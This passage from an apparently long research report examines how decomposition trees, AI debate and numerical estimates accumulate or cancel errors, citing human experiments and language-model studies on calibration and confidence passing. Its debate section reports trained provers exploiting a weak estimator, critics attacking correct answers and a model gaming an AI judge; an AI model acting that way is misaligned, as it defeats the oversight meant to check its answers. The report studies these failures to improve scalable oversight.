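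If the first debater says that 50 of 99 papers support a claim, a single error among the 50 would overturn it, so ρ is 50 and the critic can object. If the debater lists two thirds of the papers as supporting the claim and the conclusion is false, at least a quarter of those listed don't support it, so a random pick has at least a 25% chance of finding an error. Over *d* levels of random picks, the chance of ending on a false leaf is at least 1/ρ^*d*. With ρ = 4 and four levels, that is 1 in 256, so about 590 debates give a 90% chance of exposing a false claim. A tree of that depth with 99 subclaims per split would have 96 million leaves.

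This guarantee holds for each question, not just on average, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better if it can use human judgment only by asking for verdicts. The number of verdicts needed grows in proportion to ρ^*d*.

The limit is severe for the kind of tree this report discusses most. If every merge in the 121-node tree needs all three subanswers, ρ is 3 and ρ⁴ is 81, the number of leaves, so random checking saves nothing. With majority merges and unanimous subanswers, ρ is 1.5 and ρ⁴ is about 5. A false root requires at least 16 false leaves, so a random check finds one about a fifth of the time.

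Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check mathematical proofs, in which every step matters, and using debate for conclusions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. This division would leave out long arguments in which every step matters but only a person can judge the steps.

### Training debaters in 2026

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models in prover-estimator debate on questions about long passages. Both sides started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, and stronger models judged the final subclaims. Training did not lead to truthful debate. Either the provers learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses, or the debates stopped being informative.

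Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what training can learn, and argue that scale isn't the only cause. They used one model size and at most 100 rounds of training, so their experiment can't settle that. They also trained the estimator to match the stronger models' verdicts instead of giving it the opposite of the prover's reward, so they didn't test the exact game in the proofs. Still, a proof that honesty is the best strategy doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

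Simpler debates have had more success. *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* (2026) describes training in which one model proposed solutions to mathematics problems and another criticised them. The proposals became more accurate, but when the judge was weak, the critic also learned to attack correct solutions, and the judge increasingly rejected them. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Google DeepMind researchers report that a single model trained to please an AI judge at first became more accurate, then less, and that debate reduced this problem. *Debate with self play best of n optimization* found that extra rounds of debate helped where models had begun to exploit the judge's weaknesses, but a fixed critic worked about as well as one that improved alongside the proposer.

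These results are encouraging for debate as a training method, but they provide little evidence about obfuscated arguments. Mathematics and programming problems have answers that researchers can check, and each mathematics debate in *Research update* consisted of one proposal and its criticism, with no tree in which a flaw could be hard to find.

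## When errors cancel in numerical estimates

The product rule for exact answers greatly understates the reliability of a tree that estimates a quantity. Numerical errors have a size and a direction, so they can be small or offset each other. While a single false subclaim among a hundred can overturn an argument, a wrong number among that many may barely change an estimate.

### Products and sums

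Suppose someone wants to know how many litres of coffee people drink at a conference. They estimate five factors and multiply them:

people attending × share who drink coffee × cups per day × days × litres per cup

Researchers call rough estimates of this kind Fermi problems, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who was famous for them. To see how the errors combine, suppose each factor comes out at either double or half its true value, with equal chances and independently of the others. A doubling and a halving cancel, which leaves three possible results:

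| Factors that err in the same direction | Chance | Product off by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 62.5% | 2 |
| 4 of 5 | 31.25% | 8 |
| All 5 | 6.25% | 32 |

Every factor is wrong every time, yet the product is usually off by no more than a factor of 2.

The general rule uses logarithms, which turn a product into a sum. When errors are independent, their variances add:

Var(log product) = Var(log factor 1) + … + Var(log factor *n*)

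Measured in doublings, each factor in the example has a variance of 1, so the product has a variance of 5 and a standard deviation of √5, or about 2.24 doublings. The product is therefore typically off by a factor of 2^2.24 ≈ 4.7, compared with 2⁵ = 32 in the worst case. ("Typically" here means by one standard deviation.)

Variance depends on the square of the error, so the worst estimate matters most. If one factor is typically off by a factor of 10 and the other four by only 20%, the product is typically off by a factor of 10.3. Improving the other four estimates would barely reduce that error.

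In a sum, the variances of the errors add directly, without taking logarithms. Suppose the organisers expect to pay 20,000 for the venue, 5,000 for catering and 500 for printing, and these figures are typically off by 4,000, 1,500 and 500. The total is typically off by √(4,000² + 1,500² + 500²) ≈ 4,300. Finding the exact price of the venue would reduce the typical error to about 1,580. Doing the same for printing would reduce it only to about 4,270, even though the printing estimate could easily be wrong by its full amount.

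Adding parts also tends to reduce the relative error, whereas multiplying them increases it. Suppose each of the 81 leaves in the 121-node tree is typically off by 10%, and a program merges them without arithmetic mistakes. If the root is the sum of 81 similar amounts, it is typically off by 10%/√81, or 1.1%. If it is their product, it is typically off by a factor of 1.1⁹ ≈ 2.4. The number of levels doesn't matter, because the result is the same however the tree groups the numbers.

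### When a split improves the estimate

Splitting a quantity improves the estimate if the combined variance of the parts is smaller than the variance of a direct guess. For a product of *n* independent, equally uncertain factors, each factor's typical error must be smaller than the direct guess's typical error raised to the power 1/√*n*:

| Direct guess typically off by a factor of | Limit for each of two factors | Limit for each of five factors |
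|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 26 | 7.8 |

If someone can guess a total to within a factor of 2, splitting it into five factors helps only if they know each one to within about 36%. If someone's direct guesses are typically off by a factor of 100, the split helps even when each of the five is off by a factor of 7.

Comparing variances is enough only when neither method is biased. Otherwise, the comparison should use the variance plus the square of the bias, both measured on a log scale. A split can then give better estimates by removing a bias, even if those estimates vary more.

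### What stops errors from cancelling

A bias that all the factors share never cancels. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, give the example of two factors that are each 20% too high, which make the product 44% too high. With five such factors, the product is about 2.5 times the true value.

Positive correlation has a similar effect. If every pair of log errors has correlation *r*, the variance of the product's log error grows by a factor of 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*, the same factor as for correlated votes. Five factors that are each typically off by a factor of 2 then give a product typically off by a factor of 6.3 at *r* = 0.1 and 12 at *r* = 0.4. Negative correlation makes the errors partly cancel. For instance, someone who thinks only of heavy coffee drinkers will underestimate the share of people who drink coffee but overestimate how many cups each one has.

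Adding estimates that share a bias doesn't increase the relative bias, but estimates of the parts can be more biased than a direct estimate of the whole. In *Decomposition Can Harm the Accuracy of Behavioural Frequency Reports*, Belli, Schwarz and colleagues asked 87 people how many telephone calls they had made at work. Some gave a single figure, while others answered separate questions about different places or periods. In every comparison, people over-reported more when they answered separate questions.

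Leaving out a factor can also cause an error that nothing offsets. If the split omits the share of people who drink coffee, the estimate will probably be too high. A forgotten cost, such as flat B's service charge, always makes the total too low.

Finally, people may know the parts no better than the whole. When MacGregor and Armstrong asked people how many Argentines immigrate to the United States each year, the middle half of the direct guesses spanned a factor of 10. The parts were about as uncertain as the total, and the middle half of the estimates built from them spanned a factor of almost 140.

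### Experiments with students and newspaper readers

*The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments* (Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon, 1975) tested splitting on 151 business students. About half of them estimated quantities directly, and the others estimated parts that the researchers had chosen without knowing the true values. For the number of families in the United States, for example, the parts were the population and the average family size. Two of the three groups of students answered all five questions, and the other answered only three. The table gives the range of the groups' median errors, where an error of 5 means that the estimate was too high or too low by a factor of 5.

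| Quantity | True value | Direct | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| US families | 57 million | 1.3–1.4 | 1.2–1.3 |
| High-school dropouts in a year | 2.7 million | 5.3–5.9 | 2.2–6.0 |
| Packs of Polaroid colour film used in a year | 51 million | 5.1–21 | 2.1–7.0 |
| Pounds of tobacco produced in a year | 1.8 billion | 9.0–103 | 2.1–7.4 |
| Postcards sent to a radio contest | 66.5 million | 351–831 | 148–185 |

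Splitting was significantly better in nine of 13 comparisons and slightly worse in one. It helped mainly by preventing huge errors. On the tobacco question, 64% of direct guesses were off by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of split estimates.

The benefit of splitting varied widely between groups. On the three hardest questions, the group told to use the full 15 minutes made the best direct guesses, which left less for splitting to improve. That group also had different wording and a different question order, so extra thought may not be the reason.

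MacGregor, Lichtenstein and Slovic ran a similar experiment in 1988. MacGregor and Armstrong reanalysed it, separating very large quantities that people disagreed about from smaller ones that people agreed about. For six very large quantities, splitting cut the typical error of a group's average from a factor of 99 to a factor of 3. For five smaller ones, it increased the error from a factor of 1.8 to 2.3. Averaging over a group removes much of the random error, so an error as large as a factor of 99 suggests that people were mostly wrong in the same direction. Splitting probably helped by reducing this bias.

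MacGregor and Armstrong then ran a new experiment with 280 people who had answered a newspaper advertisement:

| Quantity | Direct: average error factor | Split: average error factor |
|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a half-dollar coin | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Number of US presidents | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants per year | 4.9 | 47 |
| Bank failures in a year | 10 | 20 |
| Area of the US in square miles | 34 | 1.7 |
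| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 20 | 16 |
| Car accidents per year | 93 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 17 | 10 |
| World wheat harvest in bushels | 46 | 6.9 |

The last six quantities all have true values above three million. Splitting improved the estimates for five of them, although only the improvements for area, accidents and wheat were statistically significant. It worsened the estimates for three of the four smaller quantities.

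The accident question shows how splitting can remove a bias. The true number was 24.1 million, but the middle half of direct guesses lay between 100,000 and 1.5 million. People agreed fairly well on answers that were far too low. Their split estimates varied more but were much closer to the truth on average. (The published 1.9 is probably too low, since the published spread implies an average error of at least 2.7, but the improvement is large either way.)

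Even so, only 9.0% of split estimates over all ten questions were within 10% of the true value, compared with 10.9% of direct guesses.

### When to split

MacGregor and Armstrong concluded that splitting was less widely useful than earlier work had suggested, and they proposed a test for when to use it. If people feel unsure about a quantity, the test starts by asking about 20 of them for direct guesses. They recommend considering a split if the highest quarter of the guesses average a million or more, and using it only if estimates of the parts and of the recombined total vary less than the direct guesses. The test can fail when direct guesses share a bias. It would have rejected the split for car accidents, which was one of the most successful.

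MacGregor's 2001 review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, recommends splitting very uncertain quantities, such as numbers in the millions or amounts in unfamiliar units, but only if people can estimate the parts more accurately or confidently than the whole. It also advises combining several people's estimates and trying more than one split. Using different splits helps because one may include something another leaves out.

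The experiments mostly used splits prepared by researchers, whereas each node of a decomposition tree usually has to produce its own. Lichtenstein, MacGregor and Slovic (1989) found in *Creating algorithms as an aid to judgment* that people could learn to construct complete and useful splits for checking a given estimate, but that one wrong fact could seriously bias the result.

Groups may be better than people working alone at estimating by splitting a problem into parts. Stafford's *The wisdom of deliberative crowds* describes a 2025 study by Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues in which groups of four discussed estimation questions in chatrooms. Groups that had watched a video on splitting problems did somewhat better than groups told to share their initial guesses (a standardised effect of 0.26). Averaging the estimates of people who split the problems alone didn't bring the same benefit,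 perhaps because discussion improves both the choice of parts and the estimates for them. With only 30 groups per condition, the size of the effect is uncertain.

### Little benefit for probability distributions

Henrion, Fischer and Mullin obtained a much less favourable result in *Divide and conquer?* (1993). People gave probability distributions, rather than single numbers, for quantities from an almanac. They either estimated a quantity directly or split it into parts, which were chosen by the researchers or by the people themselves. Neither kind of split significantly improved the accuracy of the middle estimates or the calibration of the distributions.

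Splitting changed the direction of the errors from underestimating to overestimating. The true value often lay above the range people were almost certain contained it when they estimated directly, and below that range when they split the estimate. In MacGregor and Armstrong's figures, at least three quarters of the split estimates for immigrants, shoes and wheat were also too high. A shared upward bias in the parts would explain this. It would also explain why splitting worked best on quantities that people greatly underestimate, because the upward bias would counteract the underestimation.

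People can also build probabilities from parts, as when the couple works out the chance of major repairs from the chance that a stain is damp. In *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* (1988), Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer derived a formula for how the random error in such estimates depends on the errors and other characteristics of the component judgments.

A simple calculation shows why those details matter. The couple put the chance of damp at 70%, and the chance of repairs at 80% with damp and 10% without. If each of these figures is typically off by 10 percentage points, independently, the combined estimate is typically off by

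√((0.7 × 10)² + (0.3 × 10)² + ((0.8 − 0.1) × 10)²) ≈ 10.3 points

which is no better than a direct guess that is off by 10. But if damp were 50% likely and repairs 60% likely with it and 40% without, the combined estimate would be typically off by only 7.3 points. It would then be close to an average of two separate judgments about repairs, and an error about the damp would hardly matter.

In *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, graduate business students answered 32 general knowledge questions. The probabilities they built from conditional parts were more accurate, and more consistent when repeated, than the ones they estimated directly.

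### Fermi problems for language models

*How Much Coffee Was Consumed During EMNLP 2019?* (Kalyan et al., 2021) introduced a benchmark of Fermi problems for AI. An answer loses a third of a point for each order of magnitude of error, so one that is off by a factor of 1,000 scores zero. Giving the same number every time scored 0.22, and the best of several simple regression models scored 0.32.

T5, an early language model, split one question in a meaningless way but still got almost the right answer, presumably by luck. It split another question correctly, but its values were so far off that the answer missed by more than three orders of magnitude.

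Later models did better but did not master the task. *LLM for Complex Reasoning Task* (Liu, Rabat Villarreal and colleagues, 2025) reported scores of 0.40 for GPT-3.5, 0.47 for GPT-4 and 0.44 for Llama 3 with a plain prompt. More detailed prompts raised GPT-4's score to 0.50, the score a single answer gets when it is off by a factor of about 30. All three models are now well out of date.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, tested splitting more directly, using 529 questions from the same benchmark and 15 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. When five of the models listed the factors and a program multiplied them, the share of answers off by more than a factor of 100 rose from 51.5% to 66.9%. Exact multiplication doesn't correct wrong values or a wrong choice of factors.

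The models' ordinary estimates were somewhat protected from extreme errors because all 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. Their estimates clustered around a few million, whereas a product of several wrong factors can take almost any value. The choice of questions may also have put splitting at a disadvantage, since half of the true values lay between about 60 and about 40 million, and in the human experiments splitting mainly helped with larger numbers.

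The ordinary prompts also asked for reasoning, so this was not a clean comparison between splitting and guessing. When the researchers gave each model one of five templates for breaking the problem down, the average error fell by 4.6%, but the improvement was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for testing six prompts. A fixed list of reference values made the multiplied estimates even worse. They did not test looking up a value for each factor, which might help more because it would improve the leaves.

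Averaging thirty of a model's answers to the same question reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%. For the typical model, about 91% of the variance in log errors came from an error that all its answers to a question shared, so thirty answers counted as about 1.1 independent ones. If the errors had been independent, with no shared bias on each question, averaging would have reduced the error by 74% to 79%. These results don't cover the leading closed models or models that reason at length, which may estimate the factors more accurately and choose them more sensibly.

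There is even less evidence for forecasts. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* quotes a 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, who found few controlled comparisons of split and direct forecasts by people. Some favoured splitting, including one in which people estimated a trend and seasonal changes separately. Lawrence and colleagues also warn that splitting can reduce accuracy if the parts are less familiar than the whole or if the extra judgments tire people out.

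In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tried 38 prompts on four language models, then tested combined prompts and added two reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. Most prompts made almost no difference. Mentioning base rates (how often similar events have happened) helped slightly, but encouraging Bayesian reasoning, in which a forecaster starts from a probability and adjusts it for each piece of evidence, made forecasts markedly worse. Bayesian reasoning is one way to build a forecast from parts, but the result doesn't show whether the models chose poor parts, misjudged them or combined them badly.

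## Passing uncertainty up the tree

The couple's subanswer "Flat B, by 30 a month" leaves out their doubts about the figures behind it. Suppose they are unsure about two of those figures. There is a 60% chance that flat B has no service charge and a 40% chance that the charge is 80 a month. There is also a 60% chance that travel from flat B will stay at 150 a month and a 40% chance that it will rise to 190.

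If each leaf passes up only its likeliest answer, the merge receives "no service charge" and "150", and concludes that flat B is cheaper. If each leaf passes up a probability for every possible answer, the merge can compare all four cases with flat A's 1,400:

| Service charge | Travel | Probability | Flat B's total | Cheaper flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 36% | 1,370 | B |
| 0 | 190 | 24% | 1,410 | A |
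| 80 | 150 | 24% | 1,450 | A |
| 80 | 190 | 16% | 1,490 | A |

There is a 64% chance that flat A is cheaper. Flat B is cheaper in the most likely of the four cases, but flat A is cheaper in the other three, which together are more likely.

The general rule is

P(answer) = Σ P(answer | subanswers) × P(subanswers)

where the sum covers every combination of possible subanswers. In this example the first factor is always 0 or 1, because arithmetic settles which flat is cheaper. It can also lie in between, as with the stain that might or might not lead to major repairs. People who carry only their best guess forward replace the whole sum with one of its terms.

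Applying the rule level by level keeps the work manageable. If every question in the 121-node tree has a yes-or-no answer and the branches are independent, each of the 40 merges has eight combinations to consider, for a total of 320. Going straight from the 81 leaves to the root would mean considering 2⁸¹ combinations, or about 2.4 × 10²⁴. Open-ended questions are harder because they have no short list of possible answers, and the rule gives no weight to unlisted answers.

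### What a single answer hides

Many systems give agents no way to express uncertainty in their messages. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that weigh several plausible answers but must pass on a single query, value or action, which later steps treat as settled.

In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026) prove that exchanging only preferred answers can permanently lose information. In one of their examples, Alice and Bob hold different evidence about a yes-or-no question and take turns to speak. Alice's first piece of evidence makes "yes" 70% likely, Bob's evidence lowers that to 55%, and Alice's second piece lowers it to 45%, so the best answer is "no". They reach that answer if they exchange probabilities. But if they exchange only their preferred answers, Alice says "yes" and Bob, at 55%, says "yes" too. Alice can't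 tell that Bob has doubts, so her second piece of evidence never changes the answer. Across all the possible evidence in this example, exchanging only answers leads to the wrong choice a quarter of the time.

### Calibration, conditions and dependence

The rule works only if the stated probabilities are *calibrated*, meaning that answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Calibration alone doesn't make confidence useful. A node that is right 90% of the time and always states 90% is calibrated, but the merge can't use its confidence to identify which answers are more likely to be wrong.

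The merge also requires an estimate of how likely each answer would be if subanswers rated unlikely were true, and of whether the subanswers depend on each other. The 36% in the flat example is 0.6 × 0.6, which assumes that they don't. If the correlation between the two favourable subanswers is *r*, the chance that both hold is 0.36 + 0.24*r*. Above a correlation of about 0.58, flat B becomes the better choice, even though the probabilities from each leaf are the same. This could happen if both figures came from one forum post, since both subanswers would then depend on whether that post is up to date.

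In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) use a coin to show that calibrated steps don't guarantee a calibrated result. If two steps succeed when the coin lands heads, 50% confidence is right for each. Multiplying the two confidences gives 25%, but the true chance that both steps succeed is 50%. If one step succeeds on heads and the other on tails, the product is still 25%, but the true chance is zero.

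### How slight overconfidence grows

Suppose every node in the example tree is right 99% of the time but states 99.5%. If every subanswer is needed and errors are independent, multiplying the stated figures gives:

| Levels included | Nodes | Stated confidence | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| 2 | 4 | 98.0% | 96.1% |
| 3 | 13 | 93.7% | 87.8% |
| 4 | 40 | 81.8% | 66.9% |
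| 5 | 121 | 54.5% | 29.6% |

A gap of half a percentage point between stated confidence and true accuracy at each node grows to 25 points at the root. A sixth level would narrow the gap to 14 points, but only because both figures fall towards zero. The stated confidence would then be about six times the true accuracy.

Overconfidence can also build up as a claim passes from node to node. If each of five nodes raises the odds of the claim by a fifth without new evidence, a claim that deserves 60% has 64% after the first node and 79% after the fifth. Shi and colleagues saw a related effect in small models that solved mazes together. The models solved more mazes with each round of messages when the probabilities were undistorted, but fewer with each round when the researchers distorted the confidence in the messages.

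### The dispute over multiplying stages

The same arithmetic can make a conclusion seem less likely than it is, and people outside AI have argued about this too. One side argues that a long list of conditions should lower confidence, as the product rule implies. People often judge a detailed story more likely than one of its parts, an error called the conjunction fallacy.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *the multiple stage fallacy*, argues that people who try to avoid this error often make the opposite one. His main example is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast, which gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump at most a 50% chance of passing each. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at about 75%. According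 to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, that corresponds to a chance of roughly 80% for the fifth stage and 90% for the sixth.

Yudkowsky blames three habits:

- People use their present beliefs to judge a later stage, although a candidate who has passed four stages is probably stronger than they thought. Even those who try to allow for this find it hard to imagine how much they would change their minds.
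- They leave out alternative routes, so some of the listed stages aren't really necessary. Arbital notes that Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid the convention fight that was supposed to be the sixth.
- They avoid very high probabilities. Someone who says 80% for each of ten stages that are really 95% likely gets 11% instead of 60%, and a determined sceptic can always add more stages.

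One election can't settle the matter, and Yudkowsky accepts that a low forecast in 2015 might have been reasonable. The 25% is harder to defend, because it leaves out the evidence about the candidate from the first four stages.

Yudkowsky also criticised Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later) would work. Kaufman replied that each probability already assumed that the earlier stages had gone well, and that there was only one likely route to success. He also wanted to see more examples of the method in use before anyone called it a fallacy. A commenter partly defended the criticism. Kaufman's figures gave only about a 3% chance that getting and keeping someone frozen would go well. If it did, the likely reason would be that cryonics had become big and successful, which would also make revival more likely. Adjusting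 about 30 probabilities for such possibilities is daunting.

The product of truly conditional probabilities is exact, so the dispute is about whether people can estimate those probabilities. Lin and colleagues found the first of Yudkowsky's problems in language-model agents doing tasks in a simulated household. Steps succeeded more often when all the earlier ones had, so multiplying the steps' average success rates underestimated how often a run stayed free of errors. This held for both models tested, at all but the shortest lengths. On chains of questions, the researchers found such a link in only one of four conditions, and it was weak.

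### Lists of cases push the other way

People usually give an event a higher total probability when they judge its alternative cases separately than when they judge it as a whole. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler described this effect, called *unpacking*, in 1994. For example, the couple might put the chance of repairs at 30%, but give plumbing, heating, the roof and anything else separate chances that add up to 50%.

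The higher figure may be closer to the truth if the list reminds people of causes they had forgotten. It can also be too high, as when respondents over-reported their telephone calls after answering separate questions about places or periods.

The forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* warns that an argument can make an outcome seem too likely by listing many ways it could happen. If someone lists ten independent routes to a disaster and readers give each a 10% chance, the chance of at least one is 65%. If each route's true chance is 3%, the chance of at least one is 26%.

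The form of a split can therefore bias the answer at the root. One check is to estimate the chance that everything goes right from a list of conditions, and the chance that something goes wrong from a list of cases. If the two don't add up to 100%, at least one of the splits has distorted its estimate.

### Confidence in systems of language models

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe ProbTree, an early attempt to use confidence throughout a tree, in *Probabilistic Tree-of-thought Reasoning for Answering Knowledge-intensive Complex Questions*. A GPT-3 model splits a question into subquestions, and each node above the leaves gets three candidate answers: one based on its subanswers, one on retrieved documents and one on the model's memory. The node keeps the candidate with the highest confidence score and passes that answer and its score up the tree.

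ProbTree scored 3.9, 7.3 and 5.2 points higher than the best comparable method on three sets of questions that require several facts. The scores measure overlap with the right answer on a 100-point scale. The 3.9-point gain relied partly on Google search results and was 2.4 points without them. Leaving out the candidates based on subanswers lowered the score by 6.7 points on two of the sets but only 0.2 on the other.

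ProbTree doesn't apply the summation rule, because each node keeps only one answer. Its scores also aren't probabilities of being right. ProbTree bases an answer's score on the likelihood the model assigned to the words of its explanation, and averages this on a logarithmic scale with the scores of the subanswers and the split. Suppose three necessary subanswers are each 80% likely to be right, and the split and the merge are certain to be right. If errors are independent, the answer is right 51% of the time, but ProbTree's average corresponds to 87%. Such scores can help choose between candidates, but they don't fall as they should when an answer depends on more subanswers.

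Later methods estimate how uncertainty builds up over an agent's steps. SAUP, presented by Zhao, Li and colleagues in *Uncertainty Propagation on LLM Agent*, combines the uncertainty of all steps instead of measuring only the last, and weights each step according to the agent's situation. An earlier version of the paper, *SAUP* (2024), acknowledges that learning these weights takes hand-labelled data and that poor estimates at individual steps weaken the result. *UProp* (2025) separates a decision's own uncertainty from the uncertainty it inherits from earlier decisions. It gave better estimates than the best existing methods on several multi-step tasks, but it relies on repeated sampling, which takes time. Both methods help a developer decide when to distrust an agent, but they do not make its answers more accurate.

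Measuring the confidence of the model at the root is not enough, because it can be confident in an answer that the model below it was unsure of. *Lost in Communication* (2026) had one model pass on another's reply and measured the uncertainty of both with four standard methods. The two models' uncertainties were only weakly correlated, even when the content of the reply stayed the same. An agent's stated confidence in its own work may not help much either. In runs of up to 50 steps, Lin and colleagues found that it didn't consistently do better than an estimate based only on the step number.

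*Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that passing confidence along can improve answers. Fan, Gao and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-8B on questions that require several documents. The first copy answers a subquestion and passes on its answer, its evidence and its estimate of the probability that the answer is right. The second copy then answers the original question.

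| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One trained model | 50.5% |
| Two trained models, no confidence passed | 47.5% |
| Two trained models, confidence passed | 59.0% |
| The same two models, confidence hidden | 50.0% |
| The same two models, random confidence | 49.3% |

Splitting the work between two models lowered accuracy unless the first also passed its confidence to the second. When that confidence was low, the second model searched for more evidence. Hiding the confidence from the second model is a harsh test, because that model had learned to rely on it. In a separate test, in which the second model reviewed a full solution to a mathematics problem, hiding the confidence lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, while replacing it with random probabilities lowered accuracy by nearly six.

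The models were trained only on two-step questions, and the benefit shrank in longer chains. On four-step questions, accuracy was 20% when confidence was passed along and 17% when it wasn't. The final confidence still ranked right answers above wrong ones about 76% of the time, but its average squared error was 0.174. Always stating 20% would have given 0.161, so the probabilities were no longer well calibrated.

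Asking a model for probabilities may achieve little if it hasn't been trained to give them. Shi and colleagues had pairs of agents solve mazes in which each agent saw only half the squares. For three of the four OpenAI models tested, including GPT-5, passing on stated probabilities worked no better than passing on a preferred move, and for the fourth it helped only slightly. The researchers then corrected the probabilities using 100 other mazes with known solutions, and the success rate after four rounds of messages at least doubled for every model.

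Some of that gain arose because the correct move in these mazes was down or right 97% of the time. A simple rule against moving up or left worked about as well as the full correction for GPT-5.4-nano, and slightly worse for GPT-5. Passing on the whole response, including the reasoning, was no substitute for calibration, as both models tested this way solved almost no mazes.

### Disagreement as a warning

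A system can also detect uncertainty without asking for probabilities. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,433 questions, which they answered from memory both directly and through subquestions. If the two answers differed, the system replied "I don't know". The researchers had checked by hand how the questions were split, so a disagreement pointed to missing knowledge or faulty reasoning rather than a bad split.

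The table shows how well three methods separated GPT-5.1's wrong direct answers from its right ones, on a scale where 50% is no better than guessing and 100% is perfect. The last column combines the first two methods by rejecting an answer if either method rejects it.

| Question set | Asking "Are you sure?" | Disagreement | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bamboogle | 66% | 81% | 79% |
| HotpotQA | 67% | 79% | 81% |
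| MuSiQue | 61% | 72% | 73% |
| FRAMES | 67% | 71% | 73% |
| Mintaka | 66% | 65% | 70% |
| CRAG | 74% | 67% | 81% |

Disagreement did better on four of the six sets. Madhwal and colleagues also report a wider advantage on F1, a score that is higher when a method catches more errors and raises fewer false alarms. F1 can mislead when most answers are wrong. Qwen3-8B got 11.6% of the FRAMES questions right, so rejecting every answer would give an F1 of 0.94, about the same as the disagreement method's score.

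The method can't detect an error when both ways of answering produce it, which seems to have been common on CRAG. A disagreement also doesn't show which answer to keep. When the strongest models' two answers differed, both were wrong in 67% of the cases examined. The method also uses 5.6 times as much text as a direct answer, compared with 1.3 times for asking "Are you sure?".

Splitting these questions rarely improved accuracy by much for GPT-5.1 and two Gemini models, and often lowered it. It may therefore be better to compare the answer from splitting with the direct answer than to replace the direct answer. In a deep tree, the direct answer to the root question would usually be wrong, so the two answers would constantly disagree and we would learn little about the tree. The comparison should be more informative at lower nodes, where a model has a fair chance of answering the question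 correctly with or without splitting it.
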